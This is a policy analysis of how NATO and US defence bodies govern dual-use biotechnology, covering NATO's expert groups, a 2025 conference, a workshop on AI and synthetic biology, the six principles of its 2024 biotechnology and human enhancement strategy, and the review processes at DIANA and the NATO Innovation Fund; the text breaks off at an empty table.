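In July 2020 NATO's secretary general also created an Advisory Group on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies. NATO (2021) describes its members as 12 experts from business and academia who had led research, developed policy or managed innovation programmes. They took their recommendations to the Innovation Board, where NATO's senior civilian and military leaders coordinate work on new technology.

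In its first annual report, the group urged NATO to improve its staff's understanding of technology, create a network of innovation centres, find new ways to finance innovation with the private sector, and form partnerships with companies and universities. Three months later, NATO's leaders agreed to launch the DIANA accelerator and the NATO Innovation Fund, which closely match that advice. The group may deserve only part of the credit, because according to NATO, both projects had begun to take shape in June 2020, a month before the group existed.

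These recommendations covered innovation in general and included little about biology. In autumn 2022, NATO appointed a second group with more relevant expertise. According to NATO, the group's 12 members came from 12 countries and had backgrounds that included biotechnology, quantum technology and venture capital. They were to serve for two years, so their term should have ended in late 2024. There is no public record of a third group.

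In its 2024 biotechnology strategy, NATO promised to create a Biotechnology and Human Enhancement (BHE) Experts Group. Almost three years after ministers adopted the strategy, there is no public record that NATO has formed the group. There is no published list of members and no publication in the group's name. NATO's account of its innovation bodies, updated on 30 November 2026, does not mention it.

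The group may still exist, since many NATO bodies work without publicity, and some of the expert research that NATO promised in 2024 may be under way but classified. Keeping the membership secret would still be a weakness, because biologists with relevant findings would not know whom to contact, and outsiders could not check whether members had financial interests in the technologies they were assessing.

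NATO moved faster on other technologies. Ministers approved a review board for data and AI in October 2022, and it first met in February 2023. Its members come from government, universities, companies and civil society, and they began by working on a certification standard for responsible AI. Foreign ministers approved a quantum strategy in November 2023, and NATO launched the Transatlantic Quantum Community in May 2024. By November 2026 the community had 24 Allies and six partner countries as members, and NATO had approved a quantum roadmap.

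Biotechnology has no comparable public body. The last entry on the subject in NATO's timeline of milestones is the 2024 strategy. A likely reason is that biotechnology matches the responsibilities of NATO's committees less closely. The Digital Policy Committee leads on AI, quantum technologies and communications networks. Biotechnology also concerns doctors, weapons specialists and the officials who buy equipment, and NATO's public account does not name a lead committee for it.

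### Who handles biotechnology at headquarters

Two directorates at NATO headquarters share much of the work, and their roles roughly match the two meanings of "dual use". The Innovation Directorate, in the division for defence industry, innovation and armaments, deals with start-ups, investment and the adoption of new products. The CBRN Policy Directorate, in the division for defence policy and planning, deals with the threat from hostile use.

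Both directorates prepare papers for committees of national representatives, who make the decisions. Staff can influence a decision by choosing which experts to consult and which options to put in a draft. For example, innovation officials might present a new biosensor as a product that Allies should buy sooner, while CBRN officials might first want to know which agents it misses and how often it raises a false alarm. A good paper would cover both the case for buying the sensor and its limitations, but that depends on the two directorates working together.

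Reorganisation can make this harder. In April 2025, one division covered innovation, hybrid threats and cyber defence, according to the acknowledgements in the STO's forecast. By October, the Innovation Directorate was part of the new industry division. The move brings the directorate closer to manufacturers, which may help NATO get biotechnology into service, but it may also separate the directorate from colleagues who work on hostile activity.

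Medical advice comes separately, through COMEDS, the committee of the heads of members' military medical services. The Brussels Times reports that after COMEDS met in Brussels in November 2026, its members met NATO's Joint Health Group to discuss cooperation between civilian and military health services. Military doctors are well placed to judge whether a new test or treatment would work in the field, but, like the rest of NATO's advisers, they need other officials to fund it.

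### The 2025 biotechnology conference

The October 2025 conference brought most of these people together with researchers and company representatives for a day at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Attendance was by invitation. The directors of German and Italian military laboratories spoke in the morning, along with a British synthetic biologist and the head of a Romanian genomics institute. Outside, Belgian defence scientists displayed a mobile laboratory for epidemics and CBRN emergencies.

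The main work took place in five parallel afternoon sessions. NATO's programme (2025) assigned each to a national body.

| Working theme | Lead body | What participants were to discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic biology | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Possible uses, and ways to limit the risks |
| Military adoption | Belgium's Royal Higher Institute for Defence, with the Dutch defence staff's innovation centre | How to connect biotechnology companies with military users |
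| Proliferation, biodefence and detection | German armed forces' Institute of Microbiology, with Belgium's defence laboratories | How to detect and prepare for new biological threats |
| Protection of innovation | US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) | Hostile investment and unwanted access to biological data |
| Human enhancement | FFI, with the Dutch defence health organisation | Responsible use of enhancement technologies |

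This arrangement gave NATO expertise it lacks, but the lead bodies had very different powers. The British lead, a civilian science ministry, and the American lead, a commission that Congress created to give advice, could not commit their countries' defence ministries to anything. The German lead, an institute that works on detection for the armed forces, could take ideas straight back to its laboratory. Una Jakob, an independent specialist in biological disarmament at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, helped chair the German-led session, so someone there had a professional interest in arms control as well as defence.

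The questions were fairly basic. In the synthetic biology session, NATO asked participants what problems defence organisations were trying to solve, how synthetic biology might offset an adversary's larger numbers, and why people who control defence budgets should prefer it to other advanced technologies. NATO's *Bridging the Gap between Bio-innovation and Military Adoption* (2025), the background paper for the adoption session, presents rapid adoption as essential to the alliance's technological lead. According to NATO's *Human Enhancement Applications in Defence and Security* (2025), participants in the enhancement session were to try to define human enhancement in a defence setting, although NATO already had a strategy on the subject.

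There was also little time for answers. The five parallel sessions lasted 90 minutes, including a coffee break, and their chairs then shared half an hour to present the results. Each had about six minutes, enough to name priorities but not to weigh evidence or settle a disagreement.

NATO does not appear to have published the results. The conference page from NATO (2025) lists speakers and session leaders but reports no conclusions, and NATO's timeline of innovation milestones omits the event. The contacts participants made may well prove valuable, but without a published record, scientists who missed the conference cannot learn which applications the groups favoured, and outsiders cannot check whether NATO acted on the groups' advice.

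### The Cartagena workshop on AI and biotechnology

NATO's Science for Peace and Security (SPS) Programme has produced a much fuller public record. The programme pays for workshops and projects that bring together specialists from member and partner countries. It ran an advanced research workshop on AI and biotechnology with the US Army Corps of Engineers, whose researchers also study risk and resilience. According to Biofaction, a company whose founder contributed to the resulting book, the workshop took place in Cartagena, Colombia, a NATO partner country.

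*The Convergence of AI and Synthetic Biology* (Vindman, Trump and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the organisers, describes how AI could speed up each stage of the design-build-test-learn cycle. Five of its nine authors worked for the Corps and one for NATO's science programme. One of its examples is BioAutomata, a robotic system that used machine learning to improve the production of lycopene, the red pigment in tomatoes. After people had set the goal, the system chose and ran its own experiments. It found a much better process while testing less than 1% of the possible variants.

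Vindman and colleagues worry that people will check such systems less carefully as they come to rely on them. Staff who no longer do the experiments may lose the skill to notice a bad one. Proposals from many AI models also come without reasons, so a reviewer may not be able to tell a sound design from a flawed one. They propose requiring human approval at critical points, chosen according to how dangerous the work is.

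They call the wider difficulty the "pacing problem", meaning that technology changes faster than governments can write rules for it. It affects many fields, but they give reasons why it may be especially bad here. Software can spread around the world as soon as someone releases it. Living systems and many AI models are hard to predict. The dangerous element may also be knowledge, which is easier to copy than a machine or a material such as enriched uranium, and a government cannot recall a file once thousands of people have downloaded it.

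In their paper, Vindman and colleagues predicted an "artificial biodesigner" that would need only a request and access to an automated laboratory. OpenAI and Ginkgo later took a limited step in that direction by having GPT-5 direct experiments in an automated laboratory. The paper's claim that AI would dramatically lower the skill needed for biological engineering has less support. Vindman and colleagues inferred it mainly from the available tools and services, not from tests with beginners, like the later Active Site trial.

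The workshop led to *Biotechnology and AI* (2026), a book of 13 chapters in NATO's SPS series. Four of its five editors had also worked on the 2024 paper, so the book develops that argument more than it independently tests it. According to a summary by a blogger at the University of Virginia, the pacing problem is a theme throughout the book. The opening chapters recommend rules that governments review regularly, and controls based on what a technology can do. Another chapter argues that countries regulate biotechnology differently partly because their societies view risk differently. If that is right, better scientific advice alone will not get NATO's 32 governments to agree.

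The book also has a chapter on information hazards, the risks that arise from spreading true information. Its co-authors include Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who helped run the student chatbot exercise that Donaldson cited as a warning. The chapter applies the idea to biological data and computer models that someone could misuse, and compares ways of balancing security with scientific openness. Scientists need to share data so that others can check and build on their results, but they cannot control who else sees it. The same problem arises at a NATO workshop, because specialists who describe a weakness in enough detail to fix it may also help someone exploit it.

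In the scenario exercises, Cruz, Mampuys and colleagues described ethical dilemmas involving AI and synthetic biology and asked how people with different interests should handle them. According to the second part of the blogger's summary of *Biotechnology and AI*, they wanted scientists, ethicists and affected communities to help decide how to release synthetic organisms. A companion chapter covers dilemmas in medicine and farming, including how much say a child should have over a genetic treatment. Exercises like these can reveal disagreements that a general principle hides, but they cannot show how likely a scenario is, and these dilemmas are fairly different from the military decisions NATO has to make.

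*Convergence of AI and Biotechnology* (Haggenmiller, 2025) gives more space to military experience. Commander Christian Haggenmiller, a medical adviser to the European Union Military Staff who co-wrote a chapter in the book, summarises lessons from the workshop and from EU and NATO publications. One lesson comes from Ukraine, whose government backed up official data so that it could restore services after an attack. The backup left out health data for legal reasons and because the records were sensitive. This protected patients' privacy but would make it harder to rebuild hospital services after the war.

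Haggenmiller's greatest concern is that AI could help an attacker plan as well as design. It might, for example, compare countries' published preparations and pick out the weakest. He proposes four steps:

1. Scientists should consider the indirect effects of their research and share their assessment with a group of security specialists.
2. Governments should adopt flexible rules and stay in close contact with researchers, so that they respond to real risks without overregulating.
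3. Organisers should hold a second workshop within six months, followed by EU and NATO research projects.
4. The EU and NATO should make their AI tools for detecting biological threats work together, and have experts regularly test members' crisis plans by playing the attacker.

The fourth step is the most practical, because a government can run an exercise without a new law and can learn from a failed one what to repair. The first is the most original, but Haggenmiller leaves the security group "to be defined". Someone would have to decide who sits on it, whether scientists must consult it, and what happens if it objects to publication. The group would also collect records of worrying research, which spies would want to obtain. Haggenmiller made all four proposals in a magazine article, so NATO and the EU are free to ignore them.

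### From a laboratory finding to a decision

A hypothetical case shows how these channels work together. Suppose a university team uses an AI design tool to alter a harmless test protein, then reports in a journal that a detection kit used by several armies no longer recognises it. If the kit also misses dangerous proteins altered in this way, the armies need to know.

Someone must first notice the finding. A defence scientist on the HFM panel might read the article and propose an exploratory team, but other countries must agree to lend specialists, and the best specialists are probably busy. If the countries agree, the exploratory team and a full task group could together take about four years. By then, researchers would be using much newer design tools, and the problem might be much worse than the original finding indicated. The panel could save time by choosing a specialist team instead,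 if its members recognised the urgency.

Next, the scientists would test the kits that armies use. The results would reveal a weakness in military equipment, so governments would probably classify them. This is a sensible precaution, but it could exclude the people best able to help. Without security clearance, neither the university team that made the discovery nor a start-up with a better detector could see the results.

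The classified report would then reach headquarters, where CBRN staff would want to assess the threat, innovation staff would look for a replacement, and the military medical services would ask what to do about patients. Each group could reasonably wait for another to take the lead. If they did produce a joint proposal, it would still need consensus among the Allies. A government that had just bought thousands of the kits might object to calling them unreliable, and the others might settle for a recommendation that Allies "review" their detectors.

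NATO could act on a recommendation for better detectors by including them in its capability targets. Planning runs in four-year cycles, so a proposal that arrived just after ministers had approved a set of targets could wait a long time. Each government would then have to fund and buy the equipment.

A government whose own laboratory confirmed the fault could replace its kits and warn its allies directly, perhaps within months, without waiting for the slower NATO process. That process would matter most to members that have no laboratory able to repeat the test and would otherwise depend on another country deciding to tell them.

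## NATO's 2024 biotechnology strategy and its six principles

NATO's main policy on dual-use biotechnology is its 2024 strategy. It contains six Principles of Responsible Use, commitments about how Allies will develop and use biotechnology and human enhancement (BHE) technologies. NATO has published only a summary of a few pages, so the full strategy may contain unpublished details.

Herzog and Kunertova (2024), in *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, explain why a military alliance writes such principles. They report that experts in Brussels think NATO members can steer new military technology towards democratic values and human rights by investing in it. Analysts fear more accidents and more unethical use if authoritarian states develop the technology first. NATO also has a practical motive. In October 2022 a group of robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, pledged not to arm their products,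 which prompted NATO officials to think about the alliance's reputation among private companies. Biotechnology companies may have similar doubts about military customers, and published principles at least let them see what those customers have promised.

### Aims and desired outcomes

The strategy has three aims. Allies want to agree a responsible approach to BHE, bring useful products into their armed forces safely and in good time, and protect their own technology while guarding against hostile use of it. NATO then sets out five outcomes it wants to achieve:

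1. Allies have reliable ways to put the six principles into practice.
2. NATO keeps up with scientific and industrial developments in the field.
3. Biotechnology improves CBRN defence, with the help of capability targets, monitoring of new proliferation threats and responsible experiments with protective technology.
4. Allies that wish to do so invest in biotechnology for producing defence materials and refining important minerals, so that they depend less on foreign suppliers.
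5. Allies limit rivals' access to biological data that could help them develop weapons, watch particular people or groups, or enhance their own forces.

Biotechnology is relevant to the fourth outcome because some bacteria can dissolve metals out of ore, and a country could use them to process minerals it now buys abroad. None of the five outcomes has a public deadline, budget or measure of success, so outsiders can judge progress only by what NATO has visibly built.

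### Generative AI and new biological weapons

The public text mentions generative AI once. The term covers AI that produces new material, including chatbots and many biological design tools. NATO warns that generative AI could fuel the spread of new types of biological weapons made with the help of openly available research. It also says that the merging of AI with biotechnology and human enhancement (BHE) makes potential harmful uses of biotechnology harder to monitor. NATO expects cheaper experiments to widen the risk to include misuse by terrorist groups, and has "grave concerns" that Russia is considering further use of chemical or biological weapons.

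These warnings are reasonable but too general to guide a defence ministry. NATO does not distinguish chatbots from design tools, although the two need different safeguards. It gives no estimate of how likely either danger is. It mentions stronger monitoring, prevention and civil preparedness as remedies, but proposes no controls on AI models or synthetic DNA orders. Ministers adopted the strategy before most of the useful evidence on AI and biology existed, and NATO has not published an update.

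### The six principles in practice

Allies promise to follow the principles at the various stages of a technology's life, which for a vaccine or a sensor would run from the first design to disposal.

Lawfulness means obeying national and international law, including the laws of war and human rights law. A ministry's lawyers would need to check a project against the Biological Weapons Convention and their own country's rules on medicines, personal data and the release of engineered organisms. Because those national rules differ, a product could be legal for some soldiers in a multinational unit and illegal for others.

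Under the principle of responsibility and accountability, people must use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and it must be clear which human is responsible. A ministry should be able to name the person who approved a product, the person who decided a particular soldier should use it, and the person who must act if it causes harm. This is harder when a company designed the product, a military doctor fitted it and a commander asked for it.

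The principle of safety and security is the most detailed. Allies may use a BHE technology only if it has passed stringent safety procedures. These can include trials and recognised standards, but NATO also accepts technology that experts have shown in other ways to be safe and effective for people and the environment, as far as science can tell. This alternative could let an army use a promising treatment during an outbreak before long trials have finished, but a ministry could also use it to justify skipping trials to save time.

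Despite its name, this principle includes nothing specific about security. It does not require developers to lock up dangerous microbes, protect sensitive datasets or consider who might misuse a design. Elsewhere in the strategy, NATO discusses protecting technology from rivals, but this is not one of the six principles.

Human agency means that people keep their own judgement and freedom of conscience. A drug that left soldiers unable to question an order would clearly break this principle, and some implants probably would too. *Neuroenhancements in the Military*, a 2022 pilot study of staff officers' attitudes, reports that workshop participants saw remote manipulation of a soldier's thinking or senses as a serious breach of human dignity. Milder effects are harder to assess. A stimulant might make a tired pilot more alert but also more willing to take risks, and NATO does not explain how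 much change in judgement is too much.

The principle of informed consent applies only to human enhancement technologies that Allies offer to their own personnel. Personnel must agree explicitly after being told what the technology does and what remains unknown about it. The principle does not cover ordinary medical care, though national medical rules usually require consent for that too. The protection a soldier gets can therefore depend on whether something counts as enhancement. Modafinil, for example, treats sleep disorders but can also keep healthy pilots awake.

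Specialists may agree more on what counts as enhancement than NATO's questions at the 2025 conference suggest. In *Enhancing Soldiers for Future Warfare*, Evans, Gross and Shandler (2025) surveyed 149 academics, military staff and officials who work on enhancement or emerging technology. Each saw eight hypothetical scenarios with randomly varied features, such as the type of technology, its purpose and its risks. Respondents called 69% of the scenarios enhancement. The figure was nearly 85% for scenarios with a brain implant and 41% for those with a fitness programme. Answers were similar across regions and professions, though 61% of respondents were academics and almost half lived in North America.

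The sustainability principle requires Allies to assess a technology's possible effects on the environment. For example, before using an engineered microbe to clean up spilled fuel, an army would have to study whether the microbe could survive and spread. The principle requires only an assessment, so if the assessment found a problem, the army would have to rely on the safety principle or national law as grounds for stopping.

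In addition to the six principles, NATO promises to consider how BHE technologies affect women and men differently. For example, a company that tested an exoskeleton only on men could miss problems with how it fits women or strains their joints.

### Why reversibility, invasiveness and heritability are not limits

For some human enhancement technologies, NATO also asks Allies to consider whether a person can return to their earlier condition (reversibility), how far the technology enters or disturbs the body (invasiveness), and whether a person could pass the change on to their children (heritability). NATO calls these "essential considerations" but does not treat them as "clear-cut dividing lines" between acceptable and unacceptable use.

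The public text does not explain why the strategy sets no fixed limits, but such limits could block beneficial uses and allow harmful ones. A ban on all irreversible changes could rule out laser eye surgery. A ban on invasive technology could rule out an implant that controls an artificial limb, while allowing an addictive pill. Heritable changes are the best candidate for an outright ban, and many Allies' laws already forbid editing an embryo's genes to produce a child. The lawfulness principle covers those bans but would not extend them to a country without one.

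Specialists surveyed by Evans and colleagues were less likely to find an intervention ethically acceptable if it involved surgery or was irreversible. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has gone further than NATO on devices that link the brain to a computer. It concluded that these must work without surgery if healthy soldiers are to benefit from them.

NATO's approach allows sensible exceptions, but it also lets a government go ahead with an irreversible procedure after saying that it considered the decision carefully. A scale would be more useful than a ban or a list of considerations. The harder a change is to undo, the stronger the evidence a ministry would need and the more senior the approving official would have to be. NATO's strategy contains the beginnings of this idea, since it suggests that medical, legal and policy officials could review an enhancement before anyone uses it.

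### Where NATO's AI principles also apply

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021 and NATO kept them when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024. The first two, lawfulness and responsibility and accountability, have almost the same wording as their BHE counterparts. NATO defines the other four roughly as follows:

- Explainability and traceability: people can understand an AI system well enough to review how it works.
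- Reliability: the system has a defined purpose, and people test it for that purpose throughout its life.
- Governability: people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.
- Bias mitigation: developers take active steps to reduce unintended bias in the system and its data.

Under the BHE strategy, the AI principles "should also apply" where AI and BHE technologies converge. A product that combines the two is therefore subject to both sets of principles, twelve in total or about ten without the duplicates. The revised AI strategy lists measures on convergence between AI and other technologies as a desired outcome, but its public text does not describe any such measures.

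A wearable biosensor is a good test of the combined rules. In its *2024 DIANA Challenge Programme Call for Proposals* (2024), NATO DIANA asked companies for a similar wearable device that tracks a wounded soldier's blood loss and alerts a medical team. Mark Rutte told the 2025 conference that developers were making rapid progress on clothing that can detect fatigue and early signs of infection.

Suppose a company makes a skin patch that measures a soldier's temperature, heart rate and the chemicals in their sweat. An AI model uses the readings to estimate the risk that the soldier has an infection, and alerts the unit's doctor if that risk is high. The table applies both sets of principles to this example.

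| Question | BHE principles | AI principles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the patch legal, and who answers for it? | Lawfulness; responsibility and accountability | The same two | Overlap |
| Is it safe, and does it work? | Safety and security | Reliability | Partial overlap |
| Can the doctor understand an alert and switch the system off? | No specific rule | Explainability and traceability; governability | AI principles fill a gap |
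| Does it work equally well for different people? | No principle, but a promise to consider gender | Bias mitigation | AI principles fill a gap |
| What happens to used patches? | Sustainability | No specific rule | BHE principles fill a gap |
| Can a soldier refuse to wear it? | Informed consent, if the patch counts as enhancement | No specific rule | Possible gap |
| Can a commander see the readings? | No specific rule | No specific rule | Gap |

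The two sets of principles work well together on safety. The BHE principle would lead the company to check whether the patch irritates the skin and whether it detects infections in real people. The AI principle adds regular testing after that, which is important because the company could change the model in a software update, and a patch that passed its trial in March might miss more infections by June.

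The principles can also conflict. To reduce bias, the company needs readings from a wide range of soldiers. If taking part is voluntary, some groups may refuse more often, so the model will have less data about them and may work less well for them. The army could solve this by ordering everyone to take part, but that would give up consent. A similar problem arises once the patch is in use, because it will give the best warning of an outbreak if the whole unit wears it. NATO does not say which principle should come first.

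The soldier's right to refuse also depends on how the army classifies the patch. A device that only detects illness does not take anyone beyond normal human limits, so the BHE consent principle probably does not cover it. If an update lets the same patch advise a tired soldier when to take a stimulant, it becomes part of an enhancement, and the army should ask for consent.

The largest gap is privacy, which neither set of principles deals with directly. A commander who could see soldiers' fatigue readings might use them to decide whom to promote, and a soldier might reasonably want only a doctor to see the readings. The BHE strategy applies existing policies on data and biometrics to biological data "for NATO", which leaves national armed forces to follow their own law. An army could close the gap by keeping individual readings with the medical service and giving commanders only a summary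 for the whole unit.

Someone has to settle conflicts between the principles before soldiers receive the patch. NATO has promised to carry out risk or impact assessments before it deploys AI, and an assessment of the patch would be the natural place to make these decisions and record who made them.

### Which of the promised tools exist

NATO said it would begin applying the BHE principles through risk and impact assessment toolkits, education and "a responsible fast track" for selected technologies. It also promised advice from the BHE Experts Group, though there is no public record of the group's work. It made DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund responsible for ensuring that the companies they support follow the principles.

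NATO does not appear to have published a toolkit for biotechnology. In June 2026, the NATO Innovation Fund's *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026) described NATO as still "building relevant frameworks" for several technologies, including BHE. There is also no public sign of a training course on the BHE principles. The courses NATO has promised for procurement officials and decision makers are about buying new technology quickly. NATO has not announced a separate fast track for biotechnology, although it has since created a general one for all new products.

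The conformity checks are therefore the only tool outsiders can examine, and the Innovation Fund has published much more of its method than DIANA has.

### How the Innovation Fund reviews companies

The NATO Innovation Fund invests about €1 billion for 24 of NATO's members. Before it invests, staff assess a company in five areas:

1. whether the product has a route to military and civilian customers, and the company can succeed financially;
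2. whether the technology could solve an important defence or security problem;
3. whether the company's leaders take safety, ethics and legal compliance seriously;
4. what harm the technology could cause, and how the company could reduce it;
5. whether the company, its business strategy and its technology follow NATO's principles for AI, autonomy and BHE, as well as international law.

The fund also consults outside experts. After investing, it agrees an action plan with the company and reviews responsible use every year. The yearly review is sound because a biotechnology start-up can change its product completely within a year. A company that engineered yeast to make fuel might start selling its design software instead, which carries quite different risks.

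The fund does not invest in companies whose "primary activity" is making or trading weapons banned by international law, including biological weapons. This rule is unlikely to exclude many applicants, since few start-ups would describe themselves that way. The more realistic concern is a legitimate company whose product someone else could misuse. Only the fourth part of the review, on potential harm, would be likely to identify that risk, and the fund's published framework has no specific questions about biological misuse.

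The fund's formal commitments to investors have also changed. The 2025 edition of the NATO Innovation Fund's *NIF Responsible Investment Policy* listed responsible use of strategic technology among the characteristics that the fund promotes under European Union disclosure rules. In the 2026 edition, the equivalent item is the broader "responsible business conduct". The review framework remains, so the change may make little practical difference.

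### What review did DIANA's 28 companies pass?

The 28 biotechnology companies that DIANA funded in 2024 and 2025 won that funding through competition, but there is no public evidence that anyone scored them against the six BHE principles.

DIRS's *What is DIANA?*, a Belgian guide for companies, describes a two-stage evaluation in which assessors considered technical merit, relevance to defence, commercial potential, likely impact and how the company would spend the money. NATO DIANA's current process is similar. Companies submit a short proposal and a long proposal, and present to a panel with technical, military and commercial expertise. The main scoring criteria that DIANA publishes for each step do not include responsible use, biosafety or the risk of misuse.

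DIANA has referred to responsibility in more general terms. In its 2024 call, which chose the companies for 2025, it promised to be guided by responsible innovation and to look for "effective, ethical and accountable" solutions. It wanted surveillance technology that respected privacy and human rights, but its list of desired features for health products, which included wearable monitors, had no equivalent item.

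According to NATO DIANA's *FAQ*, applicants must have their main place of business in a NATO country, and citizens of NATO countries must control them and own a majority stake. These rules make it harder for a rival state to obtain technology through a start-up, but meeting them does not show whether the technology is safe.

DIANA may have more checks than it has made public. Applicants must accept detailed bidding conditions, and winners sign an agreement that could contain ethical requirements. A company that wants to sell a medical product also needs approval from a national or European regulator, which would cover much of the safety principle. The products DIANA has publicised seem to carry fairly low risks of misuse. NATO DIANA's *Transforming survival* (2026) describes some of the 15 health and biotechnology companies in its 2026 group. One makes a tape that holds broken bones together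 and dissolves within a year. Another converts donated blood to type O, which medics can give to almost anyone, and a third makes a wound spray that kills bacteria.

However, DIANA also wants biological countermeasures and new ways of making antibiotics and other essential chemicals, and some of that work could have more serious dual-use risks. Britain's defence innovation body is more open with bidders about ethics. UKDI's *Biosecurity Frontiers* (2026), a competition document, refers bidders to ethical, legal and regulatory guidance and to advice from the defence ministry's research ethics committee. DIANA could easily do the same. Its board has one representative from each NATO member, so the governments that agreed the principles can ask it to.

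### The pledge to adopt new products within 24 months

The 24-month period in NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025) begins when a government identifies a need and ends when its forces have bought and integrated the product. Market research should generally take three months, and testing and integration no more than 12. That leaves nine months for contracts and all other steps.

The skin patch might meet this timetable. In 12 months, an army could find out whether the patch stays on during exercise and how often it raises a false alarm. It might not see enough infections to learn how many the patch misses, and it could not learn much about the effects of wearing one for ten years. A completely new drug would normally need several years of trials, so it could not meet the timetable without breaking the safety principle.

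The plan's 24-month timeline applies "in general" and, according to a footnote, may vary with the maturity and nature of the product. NATO leaders also agreed that adoption must follow the Principles of Responsible Use. The plan is therefore compatible with the strategy on paper, but it is likely to favour products that already have civilian approval. That is probably good for safety, but it gives less help to inventions with only military uses.

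The plan's call to accept "acquisition and procedural risks" creates further tension. An acquisition risk might be a contract with a start-up that later goes bankrupt, which would cost taxpayers money but hurt nobody. Procedural risk is less clear, because ethics reviews and impact assessments are also procedures. A government could avoid the problem by listing the safety and ethical checks that officials may not shorten, and NATO could have included such a list in its fast track for biotechnology.

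UK Defence Journal's *NATO says 24 month rapid tech adoption target is achievable* reports that a NATO official was confident about the general 24-month target for adopting new technology. NATO was less certain about biotechnology. In its background paper for the 2025 conference, it asked whether methods for adopting other technologies would work for biotechnology, and whether civilian centres should do all the testing, given the safety and security issues.

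Two new purchasing tools could help NATO apply the principles. DIANA's Rapid Adoption Service lets Allies buy a product after a successful prototype without another competition. This saves time but removes a point at which a buyer might have asked new questions, so DIANA's first selection matters more. NATO also plans to award "Innovation Badges", which the plan describes as a sign of maturity and readiness, to products that have passed tests and security vetting. UK Defence Journal's *NATO races to build counter drone marketplace* reports that the first were due by September 2026, for counter-drone systems. If NATO extended the badges to biotechnology, it could require products to be assessed against the BHE principles before receiving one.

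### What NATO asked industry for in 2026

At its July 2026 summit, NATO published a list of five areas in which it wants new products, as part of an agreement called the Innovation Scale-Up Package. Four are the top priorities of its 2025 capability targets, which include air defence and logistics, and the fifth is rapid medical treatment and evacuation. Medical treatment is the closest to biotechnology, and the blood converter and the bone tape would both fit there. An army could look for engineered fuels under logistics.

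The list does not mention detecting biological agents, protecting against them or manufacturing materials with living cells, all of which are important in the 2024 strategy. Companies read such lists for signs of where governments may spend money, and a start-up with a new pathogen detector would find this one less encouraging than would a start-up with a new bandage. DIANA's priorities have moved in the same direction. Its 2026 programme included a challenge called "Human Resilience & Biotechnology", while the six challenges for 2027 include "Human Survivability" and none has biotechnology in its title. Biotechnology companies can still apply, but they have to present their work as a solution to a military problem.

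The package also does not mention the Principles of Responsible Use. They still apply indirectly because the package builds on the 2025 plan, but officials who read only the package would not learn about them.

The "NATO Engine", one part of the package, could eventually raise dual-use questions. It is a network that matches companies with factories that have spare capacity. NATO takes no part in the resulting contracts, and the companies are responsible for following rules such as export controls. This arrangement is fairly safe for 3D printing, engineering services and general manufacturing, where the pilot begins. Factories that grow microbes in large tanks would need more care, since the same equipment can serve many purposes. If NATO admitted them, it would need to decide who checks the customers and their planned products.

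### Objections and replies

The NSCEB, the US advisory commission, welcomed the strategy ten days after its release. NSCEB (2024) supported the principles of informed consent and of safety and security, and agreed that Allies should protect biological data. It argued that NATO countries would miss the chance to set global norms if they did not assess and invest in biotechnology early. It expected the toolkits and education to be critical for future decisions, asked Allies to share what they learned about risks as well as benefits, and urged them to consider civilian uses too. It did not discuss generative AI or enforcement. The absence of the toolkits is more disappointing because the commission valued the strategy partly for what NATO had promised to do next.

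Critics can object that nobody enforces the principles. The usual reply is that national laws already cover much of their content, including medical safety, human rights and biological weapons. This is true of lawfulness and most of the safety principle, but less so of human agency and sustainability, where national law may be vague. DIANA and the Innovation Fund can also enforce the principles by refusing to support a company, and defence ministries can do so by writing them into contracts. This could work well for start-ups, but it would not restrain a government's own laboratory.

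Consent is difficult because soldiers live under orders and may agree to something to avoid harming their careers or letting down their unit. *Defusing the legal and ethical minefield of epigenetic applications in the military* notes that informal codes of compliance can interfere with informed consent, even where the formal rules are good. NATO's qualification that consent should be "in line with military health best practices" could weaken the principle further, depending on which practices a country considers best.

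A defender of the strategy could reply that imperfect consent is better than none, and that the word "explicit" at least prevents a commander from treating silence as agreement. Armed forces can also make refusal easier by having an independent doctor ask for consent without the commander present and by keeping the answer out of the soldier's personnel file. Medical professionals in the *Neuroenhancements in the Military* workshop saw themselves as gatekeepers for enhancement, which would support such a role. Participants also strongly endorsed two tests that do not depend on consent: an enhancement should be reasonably necessary for a legitimate military purpose, and its benefits should outweigh its risks. NATO's six principles do not explicitly include either test, and adding them would protect soldiers who feel unable to refuse.

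A soldier who consents to an enhancement at 20 may also see that decision differently at 50. NATO recognises that enhancement could lead to addiction, social isolation or discrimination after a soldier leaves the forces, and it wants Allies to identify such risks early and keep reducing them. It does not say who should pay for treatment if an enhancement causes harm years later, which a soldier would need to know before giving informed consent.

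The principles' most serious weakness for dual-use biotechnology is their thin treatment of misuse. They govern what Allies do with their own technology, but the strategy mainly warns about what others might do with it. An Ally could follow all six and still publish a design tool that helped someone make a weapon. RUSI's *Securing a Strategic Advantage in Biosecurity for NATO*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, argues that NATO still needs a separate biosecurity strategy and should treat biology as an area of military operations, like land, sea and air.

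NATO's public principles omit a simple question that any developer could answer: how might someone misuse this, and what have you done about it? NATO could fairly say that it has kept the sensitive details secret and that its members, not the alliance, control laboratories, exports and AI companies, but neither point explains the omission. It could add the question to the risk toolkit it has already promised, without asking 32 governments to revise or replace the strategy.

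## How United States defence bodies track and govern biotechnology

The United States has never put one agency in charge of biosecurity. The field includes laboratory security, public health, diplomacy and, increasingly, AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* reports that the only federal biosafety and biosecurity rules with enforceable legal penalties belong to a programme covering listed microbes and toxins.

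The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, governs biotechnology mainly through what it funds, buys and studies. It can attach conditions to the money it spends but has little authority over private laboratories that receive none of it.

### Who does what

Inside the Pentagon, one senior official oversees research and engineering, and another oversees acquisition, which means buying and maintaining equipment. A biological product has to pass from the first official to the second before troops can use it. DARPA, for example, is working on shelf-stable blood. In 2026 the House and Senate armed services committees asked the Pentagon for a briefing on the project's commercial prospects as well as its science.

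The Chemical and Biological Defense Program is responsible for protection against biological attack and develops detectors, protective equipment, vaccines and treatments. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) manages much of the programme's science and helps partner countries secure dangerous microbes.

| Body | Main role in biotechnology | Example |
|---|---|---|
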